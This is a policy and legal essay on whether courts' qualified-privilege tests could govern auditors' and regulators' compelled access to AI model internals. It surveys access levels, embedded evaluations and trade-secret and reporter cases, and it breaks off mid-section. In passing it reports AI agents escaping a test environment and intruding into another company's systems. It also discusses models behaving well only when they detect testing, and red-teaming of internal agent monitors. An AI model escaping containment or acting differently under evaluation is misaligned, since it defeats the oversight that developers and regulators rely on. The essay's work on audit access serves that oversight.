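# Using courts' qualified privilege tests to decide when auditors and regulators may compel access to AI model internals

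## Background: qualified privileges, model internals and the people who ask to see them

A qualified privilege legally protects confidential information unless the person who wants it makes a strong enough case for it. Courts use such privileges, and similar protections, in disputes where one side holds a secret that the other side needs to prove its case. AI developers hold many such secrets, including the numbers that make up a model, the data they trained it on and the results of their own safety tests. Regulators, outside auditors and people who sue the developers want to see them, but there is no settled rule on when a developer must disclose them. One possible rule is the test that courts already apply to qualified privileges.

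### Privileges and trade secrets

*Privilege*, a glossary entry from the British law-report publisher ICLR, defines a privilege in a lawsuit as a party's right to withhold information that might otherwise be relevant to the case. A privilege can keep even reliable evidence out of court, whereas many other rules of evidence exclude material because it may be unreliable. The usual reason for a privilege, according to *Section 14.6 Absolute Versus Qualified Privilege* (2017), part of a work on Missouri evidence law, is to foster relationships that depend on trust.

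When an absolute privilege applies, a judge will not weigh it against the other side's need for the information, however great that need is. The standard American example is attorney-client privilege. The client can waive it, and it does not cover conversations in which the client sought help with a crime or fraud.

A qualified privilege, such as the one Georgia gives journalists, can be overcome. Georgia's statute, as *EVIDENCE Witnesses* summarises it, protects a reporter's material in cases to which the reporter is not a party, unless the person seeking it shows that it is relevant, that there is no other reasonable way to get it, and that it is necessary to the case. A plaintiff who could learn the same facts from three other witnesses would probably not get the reporter's notes.

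Defamation law also has a defence called qualified privilege, which protects people who make a damaging statement in good faith on certain occasions, such as an employer writing a reference. ICLR lists this as a separate meaning of "privilege". The privilege that matters for AI developers concerns what they may refuse to hand over.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. California and Texas give the owner a privilege to refuse to reveal it in court, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work an injustice. Federal courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets, as the Supreme Court noted in 1979, but they give similar protection through protective orders, which limit who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it. A judge might let the other side's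 outside lawyers and one expert read source code on a computer with no network connection, and forbid them to describe it to their own client. Parties in federal court therefore often argue as much about the terms of disclosure as about whether it should happen.

The lawyer's and the reporter's privileges protect relationships, while trade secret protection mostly safeguards an investment. This may be part of why judges are willing to attach conditions to the disclosure of trade secrets instead of refusing it.

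### What lies behind the interface

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model's answers are good. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines them with some of the weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next piece of text. The system then picks one with a high score, and the user sees only the resulting text.

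Engineers often use "model internals" to mean only weights and activations. Disputes over access require a broader definition that covers everything behind the public interface, including the code, data and records around the model.

| Item | What it is | What an auditor could learn | What a thief or rival could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | How the model behaves without the developer's filters; whether a little more training brings back abilities that safety training hid | Run the model without permission, strip out its safeguards, pass on copies that nobody can recall |
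| Activations | The values the model computes on the way to an answer | Whether there are internal signs that the model is lying, or that it can tell a test from real use | Build a cheaper imitation; design inputs that get past the safeguards |
| Source code | The programs that train, filter and run the model | Whether the system works the way its documentation describes | Copy years of engineering; search for security holes |
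| Training data | The text, images and human ratings that shaped the model | Whether copyrighted works, private records or test questions went into it | Skip the cost of collecting and cleaning data; expose personal information |
| Internal evaluations | The developer's own tests and their results | What the developer knew about a danger, and when | Use the results as a guide to misuse; train a model to pass the tests |
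| Logs | Records of what users asked and what the model did | How often a failure happens in real use; what led up to an incident | Read private conversations and customers' business secrets |

Leaking some model internals would do far more damage than leaking others. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model has the model itself, while a stolen internal report on, say, bias in hiring advice would mostly embarrass the developer. A demand for "access to the model" is hard to judge fairly if it does not separate the two.

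Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even customers who can only query a model through an API, the programming interface that developers sell, can work out some of the model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, train an imitation on its answers, or bypass its safeguards. Only the harm that an auditor's request would add to what these customers can already do should therefore count against it.

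Auditors also want access to things outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material and contact, including board minutes, records of how the company used its computing power, and casual conversations with staff. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven advantages that developers have over the people who challenge them. Four are kinds of information: the model, data, documentation and logs. The other three are expertise, the software tools needed to run large tests, and computing power, without which even a full copy of the weights is of very little use to an auditor.

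### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the logits or the activations of a few layers. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights and all the activations. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, logs and internal evaluation results. It can be combined with any of the other three. For example, an auditor might read the results of all a company's safety tests but be able to query the model only as a customer does.

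There are several levels of access between black-box and white-box. Goyal and colleagues measured how well simulated audits performed with different levels of access, starting with the model's output alone. They then added the logits, the last hidden layer, and earlier layers one at a time, moving back towards the input. A developer could limit access to any of these levels.

Usage also varies between authors, which can cause confusion in a negotiation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on how to investigate AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that runs someone else's model. Such a business has the logs and the instructions given to the model, but not the model's internal values. The paper puts training data under white-box access, as does the glossary by Brundage and colleagues. But when the question is what a developer must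 disclose, there is good reason to separate data and documents from weights, because they carry different risks of theft and can be used to answer different questions.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns white-box access to a developer's own teams, grey-box access to trusted outside auditors, grey-box or white-box access to regulators, and black-box access to independent researchers and users. This is more access than outsiders tend to get to the most advanced models. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard case of black-box access, because deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Surveys of actual practice fit this second account better.

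### How much outsiders see at the end of 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that, in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access the public had. A few got early or privileged access, usually still through an API, under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public. Grey-box and white-box access was very limited, though some government institutes had tried deeper arrangements.

In 2026, outside evaluators began conducting embedded assessments, in which they work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is decent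 evidence that deeper access helps evaluators find problems, although it comes from a single small pilot.

The second case was an investigation into OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.

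In September the chief executives of both companies promised more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it was not publishing the information itself because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR was able to tell readers about these redactions.

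OpenAI followed in November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The announced range of material is wide. The passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) mention model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The individual terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and states that this is not "employee-like" access. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who objected that no assessor could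 read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

By early December Apollo, one of the four, was complaining in public. Its head of research said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. An outsider cannot easily tell who is right, because no neutral body is responsible for interpreting the agreement.

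Nearly all of this access depends on the developer's consent. For the most part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who receives access and in what form. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that Illinois requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use external evaluators. But a duty to hire an auditor does not by itself determine which files the auditor may open.

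### The requester's difficulty

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The regulator asks for the model's activations because its outputs may be misleading. The developer answers that the outputs look fine and that the regulator has shown no need for anything more. To show that need, the regulator would have to show that the model's internal processing differs from its behavior, and the evidence for that is in the activations it is requesting.

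Cen and colleagues found a Catch-22 across lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. The person who wants access must justify the request with facts that only the developer has, but the developer does not have to release those facts until the request is justified. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". Voluntary agreements do not remove the problem. Under Transluce's terms, for example, the company that holds the information also decides whether to release it.

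A court handles the same conflict differently because the judge who rules on the request has no stake in the secret. The judge can also ask both sides for reasons and order something between full disclosure and none. This is the main attraction of the privilege test as a model for auditors and regulators. The model still needs examination because courts built their tests for two parties with a defined claim between them, and Cen and colleagues wrote their proposal for judges in pretrial disputes. A regulator may have no lawsuit, no specific accusation and, in some places, no power to demand anything.

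Whether the model could work depends first on how the test operates in court and on its record in disputes over software and AI. Someone who then had to rule on a particular demand for access would need to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does any law give this regulator or auditor the power to demand the item?
2. How much must the regulator or auditor show before the developer has to respond?
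3. Is the item really secret, and what harm would its disclosure do?
4. Would a less intrusive kind of access answer the question?
5. If not, how much access, for how long and with what supporting information?
6. Does the need for that access outweigh the harm that remains?
7. What safeguards should apply, who settles disagreements, and what happens if the developer refuses?

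## How courts decide whether to override a qualified privilege

Much of the American law on when a company must reveal a trade secret comes from lawsuits over failed tyres. After a crash, the victims' lawyers often ask the manufacturer for the formula of its skim stock, the rubber compound that coats the steel belts inside a tyre and holds them together. When the manufacturer refuses, a judge decides during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. A second line of cases concerns reporters who will not name their sources. Judges in those cases use a shorter test, and they disagree about whether it is complete.

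### Three steps for a trade secret

The Indiana Supreme Court's *Bridgestone Americas Holding, Inc. v. Mayberry* (2007) is a convenient place to see the usual trade secret test, because the judges were adopting it for their state and explained each step. Harmony Wigley died in 2001 after she lost control of her Ford Escort and hit another vehicle. Her mother and her estate blamed a tyre whose tread had come apart, and asked Bridgestone for the skim stock formula. The trial judge ordered the company to produce it, on the ground that Bridgestone had not shown why it should keep the formula back. The Supreme Court reversed the order and told trial judges to do what federal courts had done for over 25 years:

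1. The holder of the information shows that it is a trade secret and that disclosure would be harmful.
2. The requester then shows that the information is relevant and necessary to the case.
3. If both succeed, the judge weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the information.

Bridgestone met its burden with a sworn statement from one of its engineers. The engineer explained that a new compound can take years to develop and that very few employees know the full formula. Factory staff see only codes, and nobody can work out the formula from a finished tyre because curing changes the chemistry of the rubber. The plaintiffs later objected that Bridgestone no longer used this formula, but the engineer had already explained that each new formula builds on earlier ones, so even a retired one could help a competitor.

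The plaintiffs then had to show relevance and necessity. For relevance, the court required only a modest description of what the secret might prove or disprove. For necessity, which it called the heart of the test, a requester must show that an unjust result without the secret is a "real, rather than a merely possible, threat", and that no suitable substitute exists. The plaintiffs' only evidence was a letter that a former Bridgestone engineer had written for another case about a different tyre. He had concluded that the other tyre was not defective, and had never indicated that he needed the formula to reach that conclusion.

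Bridgestone had no duty to present evidence at this step, but its own engineer said that inspecting the tyre and testing the belt material would reveal the rubber's physical properties. The engineer also said that the formula would not show whether the cured rubber was good or bad, and that only tests on the finished tyre could. This evidence was decisive, and the judges refused disclosure without reaching the third step.

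Because of the chemistry of curing, rivals cannot work out Bridgestone's recipe from the finished tyre, and the recipe itself reveals little about how the tyre will perform. Both effects helped Bridgestone, but many secrets don't combine these two features. When nobody can reconstruct the information from outside, there is often no good substitute for it either, so the owner can have a strong claim to secrecy while the party seeking access has a strong claim of need.

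### How strict necessity is

In 1998, the Texas Supreme Court had to decide what counts as an "injustice" that overrides the state's trade secret privilege. The case, *In Re Continental General Tire, Inc*, arose after a blown tyre sent a pickup truck across a highway median, where it killed two people in another car. The court held that a judge should order disclosure only when the information is necessary for a fair decision on the requester's claims.

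Both sides had asked for a simpler rule. The plaintiffs argued that a judge should always order disclosure of relevant secrets, under a protective order, when the two sides are not competitors. The court answered that this would make the privilege meaningless, because relevance is already the standard for ordinary evidence. Continental argued that no protective order could be safe, because once the plaintiffs' expert, Robert Ochs, knew the formula, he would be more in demand in other tyre cases and so would have a reason to reveal it. The court rejected this as an argument for an absolute privilege, but accepted that a judge should consider specific weaknesses in a protective order when weighing the harm.

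Continental kept its formula because the plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence. They had no other manufacturer's formula to compare it with. At oral argument, their lawyers said an expert had found sulphur on the belts and needed the formula to tell whether it belonged there. That was a sensible reason, but they had given the trial judge no evidence for it. The court left them free to request the formula again.

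The Texas Supreme Court's *In Re Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc* (2003) arose from about 150 lawsuits over Firestone tyres and Ford Explorers that rolled over. The pretrial judge had ordered disclosure of the formulas to only three named lawyers and one expert, on paper that no one could photocopy. The Supreme Court overturned the order because good safeguards did not make up for a weak showing of need.

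Firestone wanted the court to go further and protect a secret unless the requester could not win without it. The court declined, because it may be unfair to leave someone with "much weaker proof" even if that person could in theory still win. But the requester must explain specifically how not having the secret would damage the case. These plaintiffs had weakened their claim of need by saying that they already had evidence of a serious and pervasive defect. They also argued that public safety required disclosure, given how many tyres had failed. The majority replied that the number of complaints did not show a need for the formulas and, if anything, suggested that the defect had some other cause. A regulator's most natural argument, that many people are at risk, would therefore not have helped to show necessity.

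Justice O'Neill agreed with the result but complained that the majority had given trial judges little guidance, so she proposed clearer criteria. Under her criteria, disclosure is necessary when refusing it would significantly impair someone's ability to prove or rebut a material part of the case, because the information is available nowhere else and there is no adequate alternative proof. It is also necessary when the requester could not otherwise cross-examine the other side's witnesses knowledgeably, or when the requester's experts could not form a properly grounded opinion. Information that merely adds to existing proof does not qualify. Her definition of necessity is the most usable in the tyre cases, but it comes from a concurring opinion and does not bind other judges.

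O'Neill also took the experts more seriously. Ochs, who appears in this case too, had sworn that he wanted to compare the formula with what was in the tyres, which could expose a manufacturing fault. The majority dismissed part of his statement as close to a tautology. O'Neill found it compelling but still insufficient, because the plaintiffs could compare tyres from the suspect factory with tyres from other factories, and Ford had traced flaws to that factory without the formula.

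A South Carolina statute requires the requester to show "substantial need". The requester must have made detailed allegations to which the information directly relates, face substantial prejudice without it, and have a good-faith basis for thinking the resulting evidence will be admissible at trial. In *Laffitte v. Bridgestone Corp* (2009), the South Carolina Supreme Court combined this statute with the usual three steps. The case followed a 2005 crash that killed a mother and her teenage son and injured her two daughters. Three experts for the family, again including Ochs, said they needed the skim stock formula. One called it "absolutely necessary" without explaining why. The majority held that the formula would be useful but that this was not enough to compel its disclosure.

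The majority relied heavily on a federal investigation of similar Firestone tyres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, had found a design defect in 2001 without focusing on the formula. Among other tests, its engineers measured the force needed to peel the belts apart. The investigation is real evidence that a substitute for the formula existed, but weaker evidence that the family could use it, because the agency had field data, tyres from around the country and a rival brand for comparison. However, the majority also noted that Bridgestone had produced, or agreed to produce, much other material, including design reviews and test records.

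Justice Pleicones dissented. He wrote that the law required the family to show a substantial need for the formula, not that it was the best or only route to an answer. He thought his colleagues had simply found Bridgestone's expert more persuasive, and that weighing the experts was the trial judge's job. The disagreement shows a risk in borrowing the test, since two judges can accept the same definition of necessity and still differ over how much explanation satisfies it.

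In 2016 a federal appeals court asked the South Carolina Supreme Court whether the state recognised an evidentiary privilege for trade secrets. In *Hartsock v. Goodyear Dunlop Tires North America Ltd* (2018), the state court answered that it did, and that the privilege was qualified. Justice Few agreed with everything the majority wrote about disclosure but thought it was wrong to call the protection a privilege. He said the label did not affect what a litigant could obtain in South Carolina's own courts and mattered only because it would determine whether federal or state law governed the federal case.

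Companies can also use the trade secret test to protect records of what they knew. In the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' *In Re Cooper Tire & Rubber Company* (2010), crash victims asked for the history of a different Cooper tyre. It would show when the company had added and removed strips of rubber that, they argued, stop treads from separating. They hoped to prove that Cooper knew of a safer design. The judges first checked secrecy against six factors:

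- how widely people outside the company know the information
- how widely employees know it
- what the company does to guard it
- how valuable it is to the company and its competitors
- what it cost to develop
- how easily others could duplicate it

Cooper won on five factors but lost on cost because it gave no figure. The judges then refused disclosure, partly because the victims already had documents that discussed the strips.

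### Why the Coca-Cola bottlers won

In *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co.* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied the same three steps and ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its famously secret formula. Coca-Cola's bottlers had long-standing contracts for "Coca-Cola Bottler's Syrup". When the company launched diet Coke in 1982, it said the new syrup fell outside those contracts. The bottlers sued. A main issue was whether the two drinks were the same product, so the bottlers asked for the complete formulas.

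Judge Murray Schwartz accepted Coca-Cola's efforts to protect its formula as proof that it was a trade secret. The company kept the written formula in an Atlanta bank vault, which could be opened only by a resolution of its board. The two people who knew the formula could not fly on the same aircraft. Coca-Cola had even stopped producing the drink in India because the government there demanded the formula. Schwartz then considered whether the bottlers needed the formula.

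The judge considered the relevance of each drink's formula separately. The formulas for old Coke, new Coke and diet Coke bore directly on whether the drinks were the same. The formula for caffeine-free Coke was relevant because the company's technical director had testified that it was the same product as regular Coke, although it lacked kola nut extract, vanilla extract and caffeine. The bottlers had no such admission about TAB, an older diet cola, and the judge denied them access to its formula.

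The judge found the formulas necessary because the bottlers' experts could not answer the company's experts without comparing the ingredients, and nobody else could supply the formulas. Coca-Cola tried to remove the need by offering to agree formally, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the secret ingredients in old Coke, new Coke and diet Coke were identical. The judge rejected the offer because the real formulas might help the bottlers more, for instance by showing that the company had altered the secret ingredients to offset the taste of the sweetener.

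At the last step, the judge weighed the bottlers' need for the recipe against the harm that disclosure could still cause under a protective order, which is much smaller than the harm of publication. The bottlers also had reason to keep the recipe secret, since they made their living from the drink. The judge treated the formulas for unsold experimental colas the same way, because the bottlers needed them less but disclosing them would also do less damage.

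The outcome differed from those in the tyre cases partly because the facts did. The bottlers had to prove that two recipes were alike, so they needed the recipes themselves as evidence, whereas the crash victims had to prove that a tyre was faulty and could test the tyre. O'Neill cited the Coca-Cola ruling in 2003 as a good example of necessity, so the bottlers might well have won in Texas too. But the Delaware judge also applied a weaker test. He required only that the information be necessary to prepare for trial, and wrote that necessity follows logically from relevance in most such disputes. The Texas and South Carolina courts rejected that reasoning. He also could not see how internal taste-test data could be a trade secret at all, whereas Cooper got full protection for its records on tyre returns.

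The Los Angeles Times' *Coca-Cola was ordered to reveal its secret formula* (1985) reported Coca-Cola's vow not to disclose the recipe to the 40 or so small bottlers, and in September the company told the judge that it would not comply even under a strict protective order. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co* (1986), Judge Schwartz responded by declaring a list of facts proved, including that 99% of the ingredients in diet Coke and old Coke were the same, and barring the company from contesting them. He also made Coca-Cola pay the legal costs that its refusal had caused, but he would not grant the bottlers an outright win.

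This goes beyond an adverse inference, which only permits a decision-maker to assume that the withheld information would have hurt the party withholding it. The company kept its secret but lost on the issues that the secret might have settled. The judge could do this because he knew fairly precisely what the formulas might have shown.

### Reporters and their sources

The Supreme Court has considered a reporter's constitutional claim to protect sources only once, in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026). The Court held that journalists have no absolute immunity from giving evidence to a grand jury. The D.C. Circuit later recognised a qualified privilege in civil cases, and its opinion in *Yanping Chen v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025) traces how that privilege developed.

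In *Zerilli v. Smith* (1981), the court gave central importance to whether the information is "crucial" to the case (centrality) and whether the person seeking it has tried every reasonable alternative source (exhaustion). The plaintiffs in *Zerilli* had not exhausted the alternatives, and they lost. In *Lee v. Department of Justice* (2005), the plaintiff had questioned numerous witnesses before turning to the reporters, and could hardly prove that officials had leaked on purpose without knowing who those officials were. The court upheld an order that the reporters testify. The requester must prove both centrality and exhaustion. The owner of a trade secret must first prove that disclosure would do harm, but the court's guidelines do not require this of a reporter.

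The FBI investigated Yanping Chen, a Chinese-born American who had founded a private university in Virginia. The investigation ended in 2016 without charges. In 2017 Fox News published articles by Catherine Herridge containing material from the investigation, including family photographs that agents had seized from Chen's home. Chen sued the FBI and other agencies in 2018 under the Privacy Act, which forbids agencies from disclosing certain personal records.

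Chen's search for the leaker shows how demanding the exhaustion requirement can be. Besides sending written questions and requests for documents, she took 18 depositions of current and former government employees, issued over a dozen subpoenas to third parties and obtained declarations from 22 officials connected with the investigation. None of this identified the source, and in mid-2022, more than three years after she sued, she served subpoenas on Herridge and Fox. Even then, the trial judge made her question Herridge first and seek Fox's evidence only if she still needed it. Herridge refused to answer. The judge held her in contempt and set a fine of $800 a day, which he suspended while she appealed.

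Exhaustion in this sense differs from the search for substitutes in the tyre cases, where the crash victims lost because an alternative existed, whether or not they had tried it. Chen had to try the alternatives and fail. Failed attempts give a judge firmer evidence than a prediction from experts, but they can take years, and the requester pays for them.

### The dispute over balancing

On appeal, Herridge did not dispute that her testimony was central or that Chen had exhausted the alternatives. She argued that a judge must also weigh the public's interest in reporting on national security against Chen's private interest, which might be worth as little as $1,000 in damages. *Zerilli* contains a sentence about weighing the public interest in protecting sources against the private interest in disclosure. Judges who wanted the full court to rehear *Lee* had also favoured this balancing.

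The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It read *Zerilli* as weighing the interests to decide whether the privilege should exist, then setting more precise guidelines for balancing them in each case. *Lee* had upheld an order on centrality and exhaustion alone. The court therefore held that a judge may order disclosure on those two findings. It did not decide whether a judge who makes both findings may still refuse disclosure on public interest grounds, because Herridge's appeal did not depend on whether *Lee* had forbidden wider balancing or merely left it out.

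As a related check, the court did allow judges to refuse disclosure when a lawsuit is frivolous, since no evidence can be crucial to such a suit. But a claim is not frivolous just because it is weak or small, and Chen's passed this check.

A closed test spares judges from rating the social value of a news story and makes the outcome somewhat easier for reporters and sources to predict. However, both of its questions concern the requester's position. Once the judge has answered them, the damage in the particular case no longer counts, so a lawsuit over a small sum can expose a source whose information mattered to millions of people. Herridge's approach would fix that but make outcomes less certain. The court also noted that the states differ on whether judges should balance interests case by case, and it declined to create a broader privilege through judge-made law.

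The case is ongoing. The full appeals court refused to rehear it, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to halt $800-a-day fine for ex-Fox News reporter* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts briefly paused the fine in June 2026, but the Supreme Court refused a longer pause on 2 July. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket entry, *No. 25A1448* (2026), records that Justice Kavanaugh would have granted the longer pause.

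Chen then asked the trial judge to enforce the contempt order, raise the fines if Herridge did not comply, and bar anyone from helping her pay, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Chen v. FBI* (2024), a running timeline of the case. On 7 August the judge instead suspended the fines until the Supreme Court proceedings end. The Desk's *Judge pauses fines against ex-Fox reporter Catherine Herridge during review* (2026) adds that he also ordered the return of anything she had already paid.

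By mid-November, Herridge had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to *Veteran reporter asks SCOTUS to hear case on protecting confidential sources* (Johnson, 2026). Stern (2026) argued in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that a refusal would endanger investigative reporting. A ruling was still pending when City Journal published *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism* on 2 December. If the justices take the case, they could decide whether balancing is required.

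### Other qualified protections

American courts handle several other kinds of confidential material in a similar way. The details vary between courts, especially for government files.

| Protection | What it covers | What the requester must show |
|---|---|---|
| Work product | Material that a party or its lawyers prepared for a lawsuit | Substantial need, and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship; a lawyer's own opinions and strategy get much stronger protection |
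| Law-enforcement files | Informants, methods and investigations | A need that outweighs the harm to police work; judges look at whether the lawsuit is serious and whether the information is available elsewhere, and some require a compelling need |
| Deliberative process | Advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision | A need that outweighs the harm to frank discussion; judges consider other available evidence, the seriousness of the case and the government's role in it, and signs of official misconduct can defeat the protection |

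European courts more often ask whether disclosure is proportionate. They consider whether it would serve its purpose, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit. The European Union's 2014 directive on damages for breaches of competition law, for example, requires national courts to consider how well the available facts support the claim, what disclosure would cost, and whether the evidence contains confidential information. In its 2024 decision KVB 69/23, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a case in which Google objected when the competition authority planned to show some of Google's business secrets to other companies during an investigation. The authority already had the information, so the dispute concerned only who else should see it. American judges deal with that question mainly through the terms of a protective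 order.

### What a borrowed test would have to settle

Anyone who adapts these tests for auditors and regulators must first decide who bears the burden of proof. American judges make the requester prove necessity, even when the privilege holder knows far more about the alternatives. In practice the holder often offers evidence about alternatives too, as Bridgestone's engineer did by pointing to tests on the finished tyre. An adapted test could make this a duty, so that a developer who denies that an auditor or regulator needs its weights would have to name a substitute and show that it works.

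How strictly a court defines necessity matters at least as much. The Delaware court found it enough that the bottlers needed the formulas to prepare for trial. Texas required a real threat of an unjust result, and the crash victims did not meet that standard, even though only three lawyers and one expert would have seen the recipe. A regulator can't simply copy the Texas wording, because an audit may have no trial and no opposing claims. Someone would have to define the equivalent of an unjust result, such as a wrong conclusion about whether a model is safe to release.

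The drafters would also have to choose the order of the steps. Courts start with secrecy, which spares the requester further effort if the information is not secret. Starting with need would instead spare the developer from documenting its secrets in response to a request that would fail anyway. The drafters would then need to decide when to consider safeguards. Judge Schwartz assumed a strict protective order when he measured the harm to Coca-Cola, which made disclosure much easier to justify.

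Finally, the test can end with open balancing or stop once the requester has proved a fixed list of points. Judges in trade secret cases do balance at the end, but this seldom changes the result. According to the Delaware court's own survey, they virtually always order disclosure once the requester has shown relevance and necessity. That may be tolerable for a drink recipe under a protective order, but it is riskier for model weights, which nobody could get back after a theft. The harm from a theft could be large enough to justify refusing even a requester who needs the weights.

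## What happened when litigants asked for software, training data and chat logs

An expert denied the rubber recipe could still cut up the tyre and test it, but people who challenge software often have only its output to work with. Criminal defendants faced this problem early, when prosecutors began to rely on programs that interpret DNA, and most failed to get the source code. Publishers and authors suing OpenAI over copyright have since obtained much of what they asked for, but slowly, and under a legal standard that is easier to meet.

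### TrueAllele in California and New Jersey

Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, developed TrueAllele for DNA samples too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis, such as traces on a gun that several people have handled. The program produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits the suspect with how well it fits an unrelated person. The company publishes the method but keeps the roughly 170,000 lines of source code as a trade secret.

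In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory had found a DNA profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share. Cybergenetics later used its TrueAllele software and reported that a match to Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyer said DNA was the only evidence against him and asked for the software's source code. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to disclose it and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused.

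In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the order to disclose TrueAllele's code. It applied a test from a 1992 tyre case, which required a specific showing that the secret was relevant and necessary. Chubbs's expert had sworn that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he had not explained how he would use it. The defence already had patents, articles and manuals, and Cybergenetics had offered to run extra tests on data the defence supplied. The court also counted the defence lawyer's grasp of TrueAllele's method against her, because it suggested that she could understand the program without the code. This makes the standard difficult for requesters, because the knowledge they need to explain a request can also make it look unnecessary.

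According to slides by Cybergenetics (2022), Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, so the number was never tested at trial.

Six years after the California decision, the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) went the other way. Police had arrested Pickett after a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver. The judges held that a defendant may see the code of such a program, with its test records, bug reports and change logs, after showing a "particularized need". To decide whether he has done so, a trial judge considers four things:

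1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
3. what means exist to protect the company's secrets
4. anything else that is particular to the case

Pickett had a better expert statement than Chubbs. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who had reviewed the code of two rival programs, explained in a 24-page statement what he needed and why. He wanted to run the code as well as read it. The judges also distrusted the substitutes that had satisfied the California judges. Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and advised on the seventh. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. No one can check a likelihood ratio against a true value, the way a blood test can confirm a breathalyser reading.

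The prosecution had already offered access to the code, but the judges thought its terms would defeat the purpose. Adams could have viewed the code at the prosecutor's office, under supervision, and taken notes by hand. Even negligent mishandling would have cost the defence an automatic $1 million, and the defence would have needed $3 million of insurance. Perlin had estimated that reading the whole program would take about eight and a half years.

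The judges left the final terms to the trial court but called the defence's proposal reasonable. Under that proposal, Adams would work on a stand-alone computer supplied by the company, where he could run the software he needed and copy relevant lines into his report. Nobody with a stake in a competing product could see the material, all filings would be sealed, and anyone who wilfully broke the order would face civil and criminal penalties.

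The two outcomes differed partly because the courts applied different tests. A "rational basis" for disclosure is easier to show than necessity, and the New Jersey judges wrote that their state errs on the side of disclosure when an accused person's rights are at stake. They also linked the duty to disclose to the prosecution's choice to use the software as evidence. AI developers do something similar when they cite their own safety tests as a reason to trust a model, although they are not usually seeking a criminal conviction.

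### What the code of a rival program revealed

Pickett's best argument came from another program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered FST's source code disclosed to the defence in a criminal case, and a later order made the code public.

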